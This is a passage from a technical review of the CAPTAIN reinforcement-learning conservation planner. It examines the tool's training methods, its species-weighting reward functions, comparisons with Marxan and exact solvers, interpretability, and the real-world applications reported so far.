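An ordinary critic predicts only the average return. It would give the same value to a reserve network that always saves 100 species and to one that saves 150 in mild years and 50 in years with severe marine heatwaves. A planner who wants to avoid the worst futures needs to distinguish between the two networks.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues therefore also tried a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, called an implicit quantile network. Given a level such as 0.1, it predicts the return that only a tenth of episodes would fall below. When training at 0.1, a prediction that is too high is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles near the bottom of the range of returns. At 0.9, the penalties are reversed. Each training update samples eight levels.

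They tested this critic with an objective called conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes, here the worst quarter. The program ran 20 episodes, discarded the 15 with the best ecological results and trained the planner on the other five. A control version used the same critic but trained on every episode.

### The New Zealand marine test

The researchers compared these methods on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a budget of 17,000 cells on a grid of 800 × 500. In an earlier trial of CAPTAIN in these waters, *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Assist Marine Spatial Planning*, Guevara, Rowden and Silvestro (2025) compared its priorities with the existing marine protected areas and concluded that the software could drastically change decisions about where to place such areas.

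In the new test, each episode had a different random pattern of disturbance, meant to represent events such as marine heatwaves. The table shows how many species the simulation placed in each Red List category at the end.

| Training method | Cells per step | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | – |
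| Evolution strategies | 1,000 | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | not given |
| Evolution strategies | 50 | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 58 hours |
| PPO | 50 | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 19 hours |
| PPO with distributional critic | 50 | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 43 hours |
| PPO with distributional critic, worst quarter only | 50 | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 55 hours |

Without protection, 102 species end in the three threatened categories (Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered). Evolution strategies reduced this to 27 when choosing 1,000 cells at a time, and to 11 when choosing 50. All three versions of PPO ended with 15. Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained evolution strategies with 50 cells per step to check whether PPO's improvement over the original method came from the new algorithm or from choosing fewer cells at a time. Evolution strategies then equalled or beat ordinary PPO in every category,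 which suggests that the improvement came mostly from choosing fewer cells.

The way CAPTAIN calculates complementarity probably explains this. The program updates the features only between steps, so it scores all the cells in a batch as if it had bought none of the others. In the four-site example, it could buy both A and B, which have identical species. A planner that buys 1,000 cells at a time can repeat this mistake many times within a batch, whereas one that buys 50 at a time can correct itself after each batch.

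However, the run with 50 cells per step also used 64 perturbed copies of the network instead of 32, and its episodes had 340 time steps instead of 50. More copies give a more reliable update, and longer episodes may give simulated populations more time to recover. The experiment does not separate these effects from the effect of batch size.

PPO's clear advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as evolution strategies when both used the same batch size and the same desktop computer with one graphics card. For an agency that makes one plan and follows it for years, saving 39 hours of computing hardly justifies accepting four more threatened species. The saving matters more to researchers who need to train a policy many times, for example under different climate scenarios.

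The distributional critic's return levelled off after about 150 updates, while that of ordinary PPO was still rising after 300 and had not reached the same level. The higher return did not reduce the number of threatened species, but ten more species reached Least Concern. The choice of cells changed much more, with the distributional critic's plan differing by 48% from those of both ordinary PPO and evolution strategies with 50 cells per step. Quintero Ossa and colleagues think the methods agree on the small areas that matter to the most endangered species and differ on habitat for Vulnerable and Near Threatened ones. Many different maps may therefore be almost equally good by the simulator's measure, which would leave planners room to accommodate fishing or local objections.

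Training on the worst quarter of episodes had no clear benefit. Quintero Ossa and colleagues report no improvement on any measure, although their figures are mixed. Compared with the control, this version had eight fewer Near Threatened species and two fewer Vulnerable ones, but it left two species Endangered. It also ran twice as many episodes per update as the control but trained on half as many, so the improvements may have another cause.

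Conditions in the test varied too little to evaluate the worst-case objective fairly. The researchers evaluated each policy under ten random patterns of disturbance, and the number of species in each category was identical every time. Every episode followed the same climate projection, and the disturbance was too mild to move any species into another category. The worst quarter of training episodes were therefore probably those in which the planner's own random draws had gone badly, rather than those with the harshest conditions. A fair test would need several climate scenarios and stronger disturbance, both of which the researchers plan to add.

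The ten evaluations gave identical results, so they amount to a single test of each policy. Each row of the table also comes from a single training run. Training depends on random starting weights and random draws, so a second run of the same method might differ from the first by as much as PPO differs from evolution strategies. The gap between 102 threatened species without protection and 27 or fewer with any trained policy is too large for this variation to matter much, but the gap between 11 and 15 could be chance. The counts are also not forecasts for New Zealand, because the 340 time steps are rounds of purchases with no fixed length in years, and the categories are the simulator's own projections, which may not match how the IUCN would classify the species after real protection.

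## Reward functions for many species

The New Zealand comparison reported how many species ended in each Red List category, but training requires a single number to maximise. Researchers therefore have to decide how much each species counts, and whether it counts as soon as it is inside a reserve or only if it survives. Even with the same map, budget and simulator, different choices can lead a planner to buy different land.

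Suppose a region has three plant species and enough money for one of two plans. The mountain plan buys cool high ground and the lowland plan buys warm coastal forest. Over the next thirty years, farmers clear everything outside the reserves and the lowlands become hotter.

| Species | Red List category | Economic value | Evolutionary distinctiveness (million years) | Share protected by mountain plan | Share protected by lowland plan |
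|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber tree | Vulnerable | 10 | 10 | 2% | 40% |
| Shrub | Least Concern | 1 | 5 | 5% | 12% |
| Conifer | Critically Endangered | 1 | 40 | 30% | 5% |

Under the mountain plan, the shrub and the conifer survive, but too few timber trees remain to sustain a population. Under the lowland plan, only the timber tree survives. The lowland reserves contain more of the shrub's range than the mountain reserves do, but that land becomes too hot for the shrub.

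### Counting the survivors

The 2022 version of CAPTAIN can use the total value of the surviving species as its reward:

R = Σₛ vₛzₛ

Here zₛ is 1 if species s is alive at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, and vₛ is the value the researchers give that species. If every species has a value of 1, the reward is the number of surviving species, so the mountain plan scores 2 and the lowland plan scores 1.

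Training maximises the average return over many random episodes, and the average number of survivors equals the sum of the species' survival probabilities. Raising one species' chance of survival from 20% to 60% is therefore worth as much as raising another's from 60% to 100%. A plan that gives each of three species a two-thirds chance scores the same as one that ensures two survive and lets the third go extinct.

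The count also doesn't measure abundance. A species with one tree left counts as much as a species with a million, so a policy could score perfectly while most species dwindled to a few trees. Longer episodes make this less likely, because small populations have more time to die out.

Silvestro and colleagues trained their species-loss policy on this count. In the run that put 447 species in reserves, the policy skipped some of the richest units and chose less rich ones with different species. For comparison, they also drew sets of ten units at random from the twenty richest. They report that CAPTAIN saves substantially more species than choosing by richness does.

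Some of the 421 species that survived this run were sensitive to disturbance and climate change but started with wide ranges and large populations. The others had small ranges and populations but were highly resilient. The species that died out were rare and lacked that resilience.

Rewarding the planner for the number of surviving species would tend to produce this pattern. A rare, sensitive species adds one point at most, and the money spent on the site it needs might have saved several others. A hardy species adds its point whether or not the planner protects it. Training therefore steers the budget towards species that need protection and are cheap to save. But the pattern comes from a single simulation with a warming climate, which does not show how many of the lost species a planner could have saved by spending more on them.

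### Weighting survivors by money or ancestry

If v is economic value, the lowland plan scores higher, 10 to 2, because it saves the timber tree. This reward gives no weight to species that nobody sells, and a CAPTAIN policy trained on it sacrificed more species to protect a few valuable ones.

If v is evolutionary distinctiveness, the mountain plan scores higher, 45 to 10. Distinctiveness measures how much evolutionary history a species does not share with its living relatives. But related species share some history, so the value of saving one depends on whether the other survives.

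Suppose two sister species separated 10 million years ago, after their common ancestor had been on its own branch for 30 million years. Together they represent 50 million years of evolutionary history, with 10 million unique to each species and 30 million shared. One common method splits the shared part equally and gives each species a value of 25 million years. But if one species goes extinct, only 10 million years of history are lost, because the other still carries the shared branch, and the remaining 40 million are lost only if the second goes extinct too.

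Fixed values can therefore mislead a planner who can save two species from two such pairs. Saving both members of one pair scores 50, the same as saving one member of each, but the first choice preserves 50 million years of evolutionary history and the second preserves 80 million. Phylogenetic diversity avoids this error by adding up the lengths of the branches of the evolutionary tree that lead to the surviving species, counting each shared branch once. It applies complementarity to branches instead of species.

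Phylogenetic diversity also doesn't measure extinction risk. *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* notes that the 100 bird species with the greatest combined phylogenetic diversity could all be Least Concern. The study therefore treated Least Concern and Near Threatened birds as safe, then selected from the 1,491 threatened species those that would add the most evolutionary history to what the safe species already represent. It also tried the EDGE approach, which combines evolutionary distinctiveness with extinction risk.

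CAPTAIN's survival reward is less prone to this problem. A bird that survives under every policy adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which policy the training selects.

### Range targets

Conservation planners often ask instead whether reserves contain enough of each species' range. If cₛ is the share of species s's range inside reserves, t is the target and n is the number of species, the reward is

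R = (number of species with cₛ ≥ t) / n.

With a target of 10%, the lowland plan scores 2/3 and the mountain plan 1/3. But the shrub dies out under the lowland plan despite meeting its target, and survives under the mountain plan despite missing it. The formula measures how much land a reserve contains but does not account for whether the species can go on living there.

Silvestro and colleagues used a 10% target when they applied CAPTAIN to 1,517 tree species in Madagascar. They reused a policy that had learned in simulation to look for unprotected species, and changed what it observed so that each tree species counted as unprotected until 10% of its range was inside protected units.

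A target rewards the planner only for reaching a threshold. If the target is 10%, raising a species' coverage from 9% to 10% earns full credit, but raising it from 10% to 90% earns nothing more. When the budget cannot meet every target, the planner maximises its reward by giving up on the species whose targets are most expensive to meet. A uniform percentage also requires very little land for rare species. Ten per cent is 500 cells for a species that occupies 5,000, but only two for one that occupies 20. Planners can reduce this problem by setting higher percentages for species with small ranges.

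The biodiversity credit proposed in the 2026 restoration paper has a threshold too. A project earns one credit for each species that moves from a threatened category to Near Threatened or Least Concern. Under the simulator's rules, restored cells must cover 10% of the natural range of a Vulnerable species, 25% for an Endangered one and 50% for a Critically Endangered one. Because all three earn the same credit, and moving a species from Critically Endangered to Endangered earns nothing, a developer who wanted to sell credits would start with the Vulnerable species.

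### Red List weights

The biodiversity reward in the restoration version of CAPTAIN gives more weight to species at higher risk. Its basic measure is coverage, the share of a species' current population that lives in restored cells. The weights are 1 for Least Concern, 8 for Near Threatened, 16 for Vulnerable, 32 for Endangered and 64 for Critically Endangered, which add up to 121. For each category i, the program calculates

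Rᵢ = (wᵢ / 121) × average coverage of the species in category i,

or wᵢ / 121 if the category is empty. The reward is the sum over the five categories.

If the only Least Concern species has 30% of its population in restored cells, it contributes 0.3 × 1/121 = 0.0025. The same coverage of the only Critically Endangered species contributes 0.3 × 64/121 = 0.1587.

In the three-species example, the Near Threatened and Endangered categories are empty, so both plans receive 8 + 32 = 40 points for them before the division by 121. Treating protected land as restored, the plans score:

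- mountain: (0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 16 + 0.30 × 64 + 40) / 121 = 0.492
- lowland: (0.12 × 1 + 0.40 × 16 + 0.05 × 64 + 40) / 121 = 0.411

| Reward | Mountain plan | Lowland plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of surviving species | 2 | 1 | Mountain |
| Economic value of survivors | 2 | 10 | Lowland |
| Evolutionary distinctiveness of survivors | 45 | 10 | Mountain |
| Share of species meeting a 10% range target | 1/3 | 2/3 | Lowland |
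| Coverage weighted by Red List category | 0.492 | 0.411 | Mountain |

The last result depends on the weights. If every category had the same weight, the lowland plan would score higher, because its three coverage figures add up to 57% against 37% for the mountain plan. With the other weights unchanged, the mountain plan scores higher only if a Critically Endangered species has at least about one and a half times the weight of a Vulnerable one, and CAPTAIN gives it four times the weight.

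Silvestro and colleagues note that several other conservation metrics also give more weight to species at higher risk, but that does not show whether the top weight should be 64 or 20. In the reserve-design method of Bonneau and colleagues, a search program chooses the weights. A habitat may receive extra weight because it is rare or because developers are converting it quickly, and the program keeps whichever weights give the lowest expected cost. Those weights help achieve a separately defined goal, whereas CAPTAIN's Red List weights are part of the goal itself, so training cannot correct them. Researchers could still test them by training policies with several sets of weights and counting extinctions in long simulations.

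Coverage has its own weakness, because it is a share of the remaining population. Suppose 30 of a species' 100 trees grow in restored cells. If loggers cut down the other 70, coverage rises from 30% to 100% and the reward goes up, although the species has lost most of its trees. Logging cannot cause this in the Atlantic Forest runs, which hold disturbance constant outside restored cells, but the problem would matter where threats are growing.

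A species can also go extinct without lowering the reward. The simulator has no separate category for extinct species and places them with the Critically Endangered. If a Critically Endangered species has no individuals in restored cells, its coverage is already zero, so its category and coverage both stay the same when it dies out.

### An average or a sum

The text of the restoration paper describes this reward as an average over the species in each category, but the printed formula is a sum over them. A species' recovery can therefore increase the reward under one version but not the other.

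Suppose three species each have 60% of their remaining population in restored cells. Two cases differ only in whether all three species stay Critically Endangered or move to Endangered. In each case, the other category is empty.

| | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All three stay Critically Endangered | 3 × 0.6 × 64/121 + 32/121 = 1.217 | 0.6 × 64/121 + 32/121 = 0.582 |
| All three move to Endangered | 3 × 0.6 × 32/121 + 64/121 = 1.005 | 0.6 × 32/121 + 64/121 = 0.688 |

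The average rises when the species improve, but the sum falls. In general, if n species have coverage c, the sum is (64nc + 32)/121 before the move and (32nc + 64)/121 afterwards, so the move raises the sum only if nc is less than 1. It would do so for two species with 40% coverage, but not for three with 60%. The move raises the average whenever coverage is below 100%, regardless of n.

The researchers probably intended the average. It always lies between 0 and 1, so it is comparable with the carbon reward, where 1 means full recovery of the lost carbon. In a training landscape of 250 species with the typical mix of categories, a sum would reach about 10 if every species had 30% coverage. Even with a small weight, the biodiversity reward would then dominate the carbon reward. Readers can check the researchers' public code to see which version they trained on.

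The average can also penalise recovery. Suppose two Critically Endangered species have coverage of 90% and 10%, and the only Endangered species has 50%. The two categories contribute (0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 32) / 121 = 0.397. If the first species recovers enough to become Endangered, average coverage falls to 10% among the Critically Endangered and rises to 70% among the Endangered, so the contribution drops to (0.1 × 64 + 0.7 × 32) / 121 = 0.238. No species is worse off, but the planner loses 40% of this part of its reward. The sum also falls in this case.

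Averaging also makes each species' weight depend on how many others are in its category. The researchers' test landscapes began with an average of 30 Critically Endangered and 87 Endangered species, so each Critically Endangered species had a weight of 64/30, or 2.1, and each Endangered species had a weight of 32/87, or 0.37. The ratio between these weights was almost six to one, compared with a nominal ratio of two to one. In a region with 200 Critically Endangered species and 50 Endangered ones, an Endangered species would count for twice as much as a Critically Endangered one.

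A simpler reward would subtract the weight of every species' current category and leave coverage out. Any move to a safer category would then raise the score, whatever happened to the other species. An earlier study by Silvestro and colleagues similarly used the number of extinct or threatened species as a negative reward. But a reward like this gives no credit for progress within a category, so the planner would have less to learn from early in training.

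### Measuring success by the planner's own action

The simulator also lowers a species' risk category according to how much of its natural range lies in restored cells. Restoring land where a species already lives therefore lowers its recorded extinction risk by definition. These risk categories are also the main evidence that the restoration worked.

The effect can be large for a widespread species. The Atlantic Forest runs restore about 30% of all cells. Cells chosen at random would contain roughly 30% of the range of a species that lives throughout the forest. That is enough to lower its risk by two categories, from Critically Endangered to Vulnerable, even if no trees were added.

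In the headline result for the Atlantic Forest, the policy trained on biodiversity and cost left at most one of the dataset's roughly 420 Critically Endangered and Endangered species in those categories. To leave them, a species needed restored cells in only 10% or 25% of its natural range, depending on its category. The result therefore shows that the policy restored cells in the ranges of almost all these species, which is useful, but it does not show that the species became safe. Even the policy trained on carbon and cost, with no reward for biodiversity, left only 15 to 38 species in the two categories.

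The measure is only partly circular. A restored cell counts only while the species lives there, and a shrinking range counts against the policy. Comparisons between policies are still informative because the same rule applies to all of them. Policies also do not automatically achieve wide coverage. In the invented test landscapes, the carbon policy lowered the risk category of only 30% of species, compared with 71–76% under policies that included biodiversity.

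The IUCN's assessors use population size, range size and rates of decline, so a new reserve does not change a species' category until the species responds. Silvestro and colleagues mention population size and its trend as alternative criteria for the simulator, and either would remove the circularity. The survivor count in the 2022 version already avoids it, because a species that goes extinct inside a reserve is not counted as a survivor. The restoration paper has eight authors, four of whom co-founded the company Captain Technologies, which is a further reason to test the policies on an outcome that someone else has chosen.

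### Counting rarity twice

A reward based on shares gives extra weight to species with small ranges, before any Red List weight applies. Restoring one cell adds 25% to the coverage of a species spread evenly over four cells, but only 0.25% to that of a species spread evenly over 400. With Red List weights of 8 for Near Threatened and 64 for Critically Endangered, a Near Threatened species in four cells gains 8 × 25% = 2 points per restored cell, before any division. A Critically Endangered species in 400 cells gains 64 × 0.25% = 0.16, so the less threatened species counts for more than twelve times as much.

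Range size also affects the category. In the invented training landscapes, the starting category depends on

r = (A / Aₘₐₓ)^0.3 × (share of the range left after disturbance),

where A is the species' natural range and Aₘₐₓ is the largest range of any species. Values below 0.6 mean Critically Endangered. A species with a tenth of the largest range has an r of at most 0.1^0.3 = 0.50, so it starts as Critically Endangered even if nothing disturbs it. Its small range then raises its score twice, once through the Red List weight and again through the share.

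Favouring such species can be justified, since one fire or new road can destroy a large part of a small range. But researchers who favour them should choose the size of the bonus, whereas here it results from multiplying two separate rules. As a result, a few cells may dominate the reward. *Using the STAR metric to support nature-positive outcomes*, a guide to another score based on extinction risk, lists a skewed distribution of scores among the points users need to understand.

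### Species with little data

Species can be weighted by Red List category only if they have one, and many do not. The Atlantic Forest runs assign missing categories at random, so an unassessed tree could have a weight of 64 in one run and 1 in the next. Across the 30 runs, the number of species in the two highest categories varied from 391 to 453. When the reward is an average, each species randomly added to the Critically Endangered category also reduces the weight of the species that assessors placed there.

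Random draws treat unassessed species as if they faced the same risks as assessed ones. If rare and poorly studied species are more often in danger, the method underestimates how much protection they need. Species dropped because they lacked a usable distribution model effectively have a weight of zero, whatever their true category. Leaving out unassessed species would also give them a weight of zero, and the STAR guide notes that the global version of the score covers only fully assessed groups.

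Planners can also predict the missing categories from what is known about each species. *Inferring the extinction risk of marine fish to inform global conservation priorities* added species with a predicted threatened status to a global plan to see how the priorities would change. It used Zonation to rank more than 3.6 million ocean cells for 13,195 fish species, multiplying each species' share of range in a cell by a weight. CAPTAIN could use predictions in the same way, and Silvestro and colleagues suggest machine learning as a better method than random draws. A predicted category can be wrong, so a planner would need to repeat the analysis with the alternatives, especially for narrow-ranged species whose weight might be either 8 or 64.

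### Triage by weight

No budget can save every species, so each of these rewards implies triage. A planner rewarded for the number of species that survive will neglect those that are expensive to save. Weighting species by their Red List status directs money to those closest to extinction, even where buying land would not help them.

According to the University of Cambridge's *status threats and conservation critically endangered species*, more than half of Critically Endangered species need protection of their last remaining sites. For these species, a high weight on coverage directs money to what they need. But almost half need targeted action to avoid extinction, and the main threats include invasive species, agriculture and logging. If introduced goats eat every seedling of a rare shrub, a planner who buys the land but leaves the goats earns the full reward without saving the shrub.

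A more defensible rule multiplies the weight by what the action would change:

priority = weight × increase in the probability of survival ÷ cost.

Suppose protecting the conifer costs 4 and raises its chance of survival by only 5 percentage points because a disease is killing it. Its priority is 64 × 0.05 / 4 = 0.8. If spending the same amount on the timber tree raises its chance of survival by 50 points, its priority is 16 × 0.5 / 4 = 2, so the timber tree comes first despite its lower weight. If the conifer were healthy and the money bought its last site, raising its chance of survival by 50 points, its priority would be 8.

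Resurrecting extinct species is an extreme case of the same trade-off. *Spending limited resources on de-extinction could lead to net biodiversity loss* (2017) used similar living species to predict what conservation work resurrected species would need in New Zealand and New South Wales. It then estimated how maintaining them would affect threatened living species funded from the same budget. Even if an outside sponsor paid for the resurrection, looking after the returned populations could lead to the loss of more species than were restored.

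Critics can reasonably object that a low estimate of survival may be wrong, and that giving up on a species because of it makes the estimate come true. Extinction is also permanent, whereas action for a Vulnerable species can often wait a few years. The budget may not be fixed either, because a species close to extinction can attract donations that would never go to a common shrub. These are good reasons to give endangered species extra weight and to be cautious about declaring any species hopeless, but they do not justify spending on an action that has no effect.

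Some planners may reject all trade-offs between species. Silvestro and colleagues propose including local people's preferences by maximising the satisfaction of the worst-served group, and warn that a weighted average can hide a group that does badly. The same rule applied to species' coverage would choose the lowland plan, because its lowest coverage is 5% and the mountain plan's is 2%. However, the rule suits species less well than people, because a species that no reserve could help might absorb the whole budget and still be the worst-served.

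CAPTAIN could combine urgency with effectiveness by returning to the survivor formula and setting v to each species' Red List weight at the start of the episode. The mountain plan would then score 1 + 64 = 65 and the lowland plan 16. The planner would receive no reward for species that die inside reserves, and its purchases could not change the weights. Averaged over many episodes, this reward measures how much each policy raises the survival chances of the species most at risk, to the extent that the simulator estimates those chances correctly.

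## Comparison with established planning software

Planners have little reason to use a neural network if their existing software would choose land that is equally good for preventing extinctions. Of the 266 European planning studies that Jung and colleagues reviewed, 31% used Marxan, 20% used Zonation, and 19.4% used exact methods such as the integer programming in prioritizr. When Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN in 2022, they compared it with random choice, with choosing among the richest sites, and with one established program, Marxan.

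### Contests in simulated landscapes

The researchers ran both programs on 250 simulated landscapes with a fixed budget and counted the species lost. In one comparison, each program spent the whole budget at once. In the other, each program added one protection unit per time step.

| Purchases | Survey data for CAPTAIN | Landscapes in which CAPTAIN did better | Average reduction in species loss compared with Marxan |
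|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget at once | First step only | 64% (160 of 250) | 9.2% |
| One unit per step | Every step | 77.2% (193 of 250) | 18.5% |

If these are relative reductions and Marxan's network loses 50 species, CAPTAIN's would lose about 45 in the first comparison and 41 in the second. Two equally good programs would each win in about 125 of the 250 landscapes, so CAPTAIN's 160 wins are far more than chance would produce. But Marxan did at least as well in the other 90, and in 57 when the programs bought one unit at a time.

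The wider gap in the second comparison has at least two possible causes. CAPTAIN spread out its purchases, and it also received new surveys at every step. Repeated surveys alone had improved its results in the monitoring experiment. The main text of the 2022 paper does not specify whether Marxan received the new surveys too. If it did not, some of the 18.5% comes from better data rather than better planning.

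### The trees of Madagascar

Silvestro and colleagues also compared the programs on a real map. Carrasco and colleagues had used Marxan in 2020 to plan reserves for Madagascar's endemic trees, and their data covered 1,517 species in 22,394 units of 5 × 5 km. Species distribution models had estimated where each tree could live, but a cleared hillside may no longer have the trees that a model predicts. The CAPTAIN researchers therefore gave each species a random sensitivity d between 0 and 1, and kept it in a unit with probability

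p = 1 − d × D,

where D is the disturbance in the unit. A tree with d = 0.5 has a 70% chance of being present where D = 0.6. The researchers repeated the random draws 50 times, which gave them 50 versions of the map.

Each unit's cost was proportional to its disturbance. The budget could buy the cheapest 10% of units (2,239), or fewer if some were more expensive. The target was to protect at least 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN bought all its units in one step. Marxan searched each version of the map 100 times, with a million iterations per search, and the researchers kept the best result. They ran Marxan with the original study's penalty for scattered reserves, and also without it because CAPTAIN has no such penalty.

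CAPTAIN met the target for all 1,517 species in 34 of the 50 versions, while Marxan did so in at most one. The median share of a species' range inside the reserves was 22% for CAPTAIN and 14% for Marxan.

The first result is impressive for a policy that had never trained on Madagascar, but it may overstate the gap. A plan fails if a single species ends up with 9.9% of its range protected, so Marxan could fail in 49 versions by missing only a few species each time. The average number of species that missed the target, given in the supplement, is a better measure of how far each program fell short.

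The medians are not directly comparable either. Marxan's score does not improve when a network protects more than the target, and it worsens with every extra unit, so Marxan does not search for networks that protect 22% of a range when 10% is enough. The researchers also did not simulate whether the trees would survive in the chosen reserves, so the Madagascar results measure representation, not extinctions.

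### Marxan with a budget

CAPTAIN is designed to achieve as much as possible with a fixed budget, but Marxan normally has no budget limit. To compare them, Silvestro and colleagues added a penalty for exceeding the budget to Marxan's score, as other researchers had done. But if the score also includes the cost of the land, Marxan may select a cheaper plan and leave part of the budget unspent.

In the four-site example with a budget of 5, the best purchase is A and D, which misses two of the eight species. If Marxan's penalty is 2 per missed species, this plan scores 5 + (2 × 2) = 9, and no other affordable plan scores lower. If the penalty is 0.75, the same plan scores 5 + (2 × 0.75) = 6.5, but buying only D scores 1 + (6 × 0.75) = 5.5. Marxan would then buy only D, leaving four-fifths of the budget unspent and missing six species.

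Marxan's performance under a budget therefore depends partly on a penalty that the user chooses. The main text of the 2022 paper lists the penalty for overspending and the search settings, but not the penalty for missing a species' target. The researchers published their scripts, so others could rerun the Madagascar test with different penalties to see how much of the gap comes from Marxan's settings rather than Marxan itself.

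### A stronger opponent for the static tests

Exact solvers also beat Marxan at choosing a network in one step in the Pacific Northwest study by Schuster and colleagues. For Madagascar, we can work out how an exact solver would have performed without running one.

CAPTAIN found a network that met every target within the budget in 34 of the 50 versions of the map (68%). The cheapest network that meets every target cannot cost more than CAPTAIN's, so an exact solver with the same data, if allowed to run to completion, would succeed in all 34 versions and perhaps in some of the other 16. It would also prove which versions had no solution. The size of the map should not be an obstacle, since prioritizr has solved problems with more than six times as many units. Marxan succeeded in 2% of the versions, so its search or settings missed many networks that were available.

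Planners could also use an exact solver to maximise the average share of range protected within the budget, keeping the 10% targets as constraints. In the 34 versions where CAPTAIN met every target, its network would be one of the solver's candidates, so the solver's solution would have at least as high an average.

This reasoning does not apply to the simulated landscapes, where the score was the number of species lost. A reserve network can represent the most species and still lose more of them later. CAPTAIN had a different advantage on these landscapes, because it had trained on landscapes from the same simulator that scored the comparison.

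Suppose two sites cost the same. One has three common species that almost always survive in the simulator without protection, and the other has two rare species that almost always die out without it. A program set to represent as many species as possible selects the first site. A policy trained in the simulator learns to favour rare species, so it selects the second site and saves two more species. This preference is useful if rare species die out for the same reasons in real forests, but it comes from information about the simulator rather than a better method of optimisation. Marxan's users could supply some of that information by setting higher targets for rare species. A fairer test would tune those targets in CAPTAIN's training landscapes, then score every program in a simulator written by another team.

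CAPTAIN is potentially most useful when the order of purchases matters, as in the earlier logging example, but Marxan is a weak baseline for this task too. In the nine-site test by Bonneau and colleagues, rerunning Marxan every year did worse than a simple rule that bought whichever site added the most habitat for its price. That rule did not look ahead, so outperforming Marxan does not show that CAPTAIN learned to plan ahead. Better baselines would be the tuned version of that rule and prioritizr rerun at every step.

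Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Quintero Ossa and colleagues cite the 2022 result as evidence that CAPTAIN can substantially outperform Marxan, but they compared their own methods only with each other, with CAPTAIN's original training method and with a scenario without protection. The developers of Marxan and Zonation do not seem to have published a reply to the 2022 result. Silvestro and colleagues thank Atte Moilanen, who developed Zonation, for feedback on an earlier draft, but that does not mean he endorsed their comparison.

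### Explaining the plan

The 2022 paper also claims that CAPTAIN's maps are easier to interpret than Marxan's because they show priorities at a finer spatial resolution. On the maps of Madagascar, the colour of each unit shows how many of the 50 plans included it. Part of the difference may come from how the programs search. After training, CAPTAIN always takes the units with the highest scores, whereas Marxan's random search can return a different network each time, even from the same data. Averaging those networks blurs the map, but the blur can be useful because it shows planners where they could swap one site for another without making the plan much worse.

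Jung and colleagues use "interpretability" differently, to mean how easily analysts can explain a solution and understand how uncertain data and models have affected it. They see promise in reinforcement learning for highly dynamic problems, but call it a typical "black box" because its solutions are hard to interpret in this sense. This matters because farmers who may lose land will ask why the plan includes it. Demand for transparent methods often leads planners to use simple scores, even though these are imprecise and can mislead. About a fifth of the European studies ranked or scored sites.

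A planner can answer the farmer's question with an exact solver by solving the problem again without the site. In the four-site example, the cheapest network that covers all eight species costs 7. Without site A it costs 8, because the planner has to buy B instead, and without site C no network covers every species. A planner can also rerun CAPTAIN without a site, but the result is harder to interpret. The policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, so the second plan could even be better than the first.

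The restoration version of the network has only 56 connection weights, so an analyst can calculate which features caused one cell to outrank another. Justifying the weights themselves is harder, because the only reason to trust them is that they scored well in training, and those scores depend on the simulator's assumptions about how species grow and die.

The developers' main response is that people should make the final decision. The 2022 paper states that AI should not replace human judgment. In The Conversation's interview *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation*, Silvestro said that protecting nature must remain in human hands because cultural value and the fair distribution of resources are hard to quantify. More recently, Silvestro and colleagues proposed showing draft plans to local people and retraining the policy on their preferences. These safeguards could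 stop an unacceptable plan, but they do not explain why the program chose one forest over another, and the people who have to approve or reject a plan need that explanation.

### Use so far

In the interview, Silvestro described the Madagascar study as an experiment showing that CAPTAIN works with real data, and hoped that it could guide planning. One of the most important areas the study identified was in the Sava region, which already has a long-established national park, Marojejy. This agreement is reassuring about the method, but it is weak evidence that CAPTAIN finds good sites that people have missed. Campaign for Nature describes a nationally led effort in Madagascar to fast-track the protection of priority areas within two years, so new reserves there would not by themselves show that anyone had followed a CAPTAIN map.

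In New Zealand, researchers have used CAPTAIN in a proof-of-concept study and to compare training methods. *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) modelled the habitats of ten forest bird species in North Rhine-Westphalia from 2016 to 2024, then trained CAPTAIN to select the most valuable 30% of forest sites. The best sites were in the south-east of the state, and including the opportunity cost of conservation produced similarly strong outcomes for the most endangered birds. A related conference abstract, *Integrating Open-Source Data and Advanced Machine Learning for Forest Conservation Prioritisation* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026), presents the approach as transferable to other regions and ecosystems.

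Neither abstract mentions a comparison with other planning software. *Navigating trade-offs across ownership and ecological priorities in forest conservation planning* applies conventional systematic planning to the same state's forests, but its scenarios have a target of 10% strict protection, so differences between the two sets of maps would not show which method is better. A direct test would need to use the same birds, costs and area for both methods.

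In *Maximizing Nature-Based Solutions Using Artificial Intelligence*, Alejo, Luers and colleagues (2026) used CAPTAIN to choose land that would raise the protected share of Canada to 30%. This is the most independent application, since none of the five co-wrote the 2022 paper. They trained the policy on 100 invented landscapes, then applied it to a map of Canada divided into 10 × 10 km cells. For validation, they compared its choices with a random selection and with existing protected areas.

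Both are weak baselines, but in a scenario that favoured intact habitats, CAPTAIN still did worse than the existing reserves on an important measure. The land it chose averaged 5.6 threatened species per 100 square kilometres, compared with 7.73 in existing protected areas. More than 30% of the chosen land was in the Arctic. Favouring intact land may make a lower figure unavoidable, or the policy may have failed to select places that were both intact and rich in threatened species. Comparing its choices with an exact solution would show which explanation is right.

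No government appears to have created a reserve based on a CAPTAIN plan. *AI-driven study maps Canada's best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (2026), a summary from Sustainability in the Digital Age, the institute behind the Canadian study, calls the work the scientific foundation of the federal nature strategy but does not report that the government has adopted the study's maps. Quintero Ossa and colleagues point out that turning any recommended network into reserves involves legal and political processes that the model does not represent.

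Older software often lacks a record of implementation too. According to Jung and colleagues, nobody knows which European planning studies have led to new protected areas. The median study had no citations in policy documents, and a first citation could take more than four years on average, so it is still early to judge a program introduced in 2022. Studies that involved stakeholders received more policy citations, which puts CAPTAIN at a disadvantage for now because, as its developers acknowledge, it lacks an effective way to account for local knowledge and needs.

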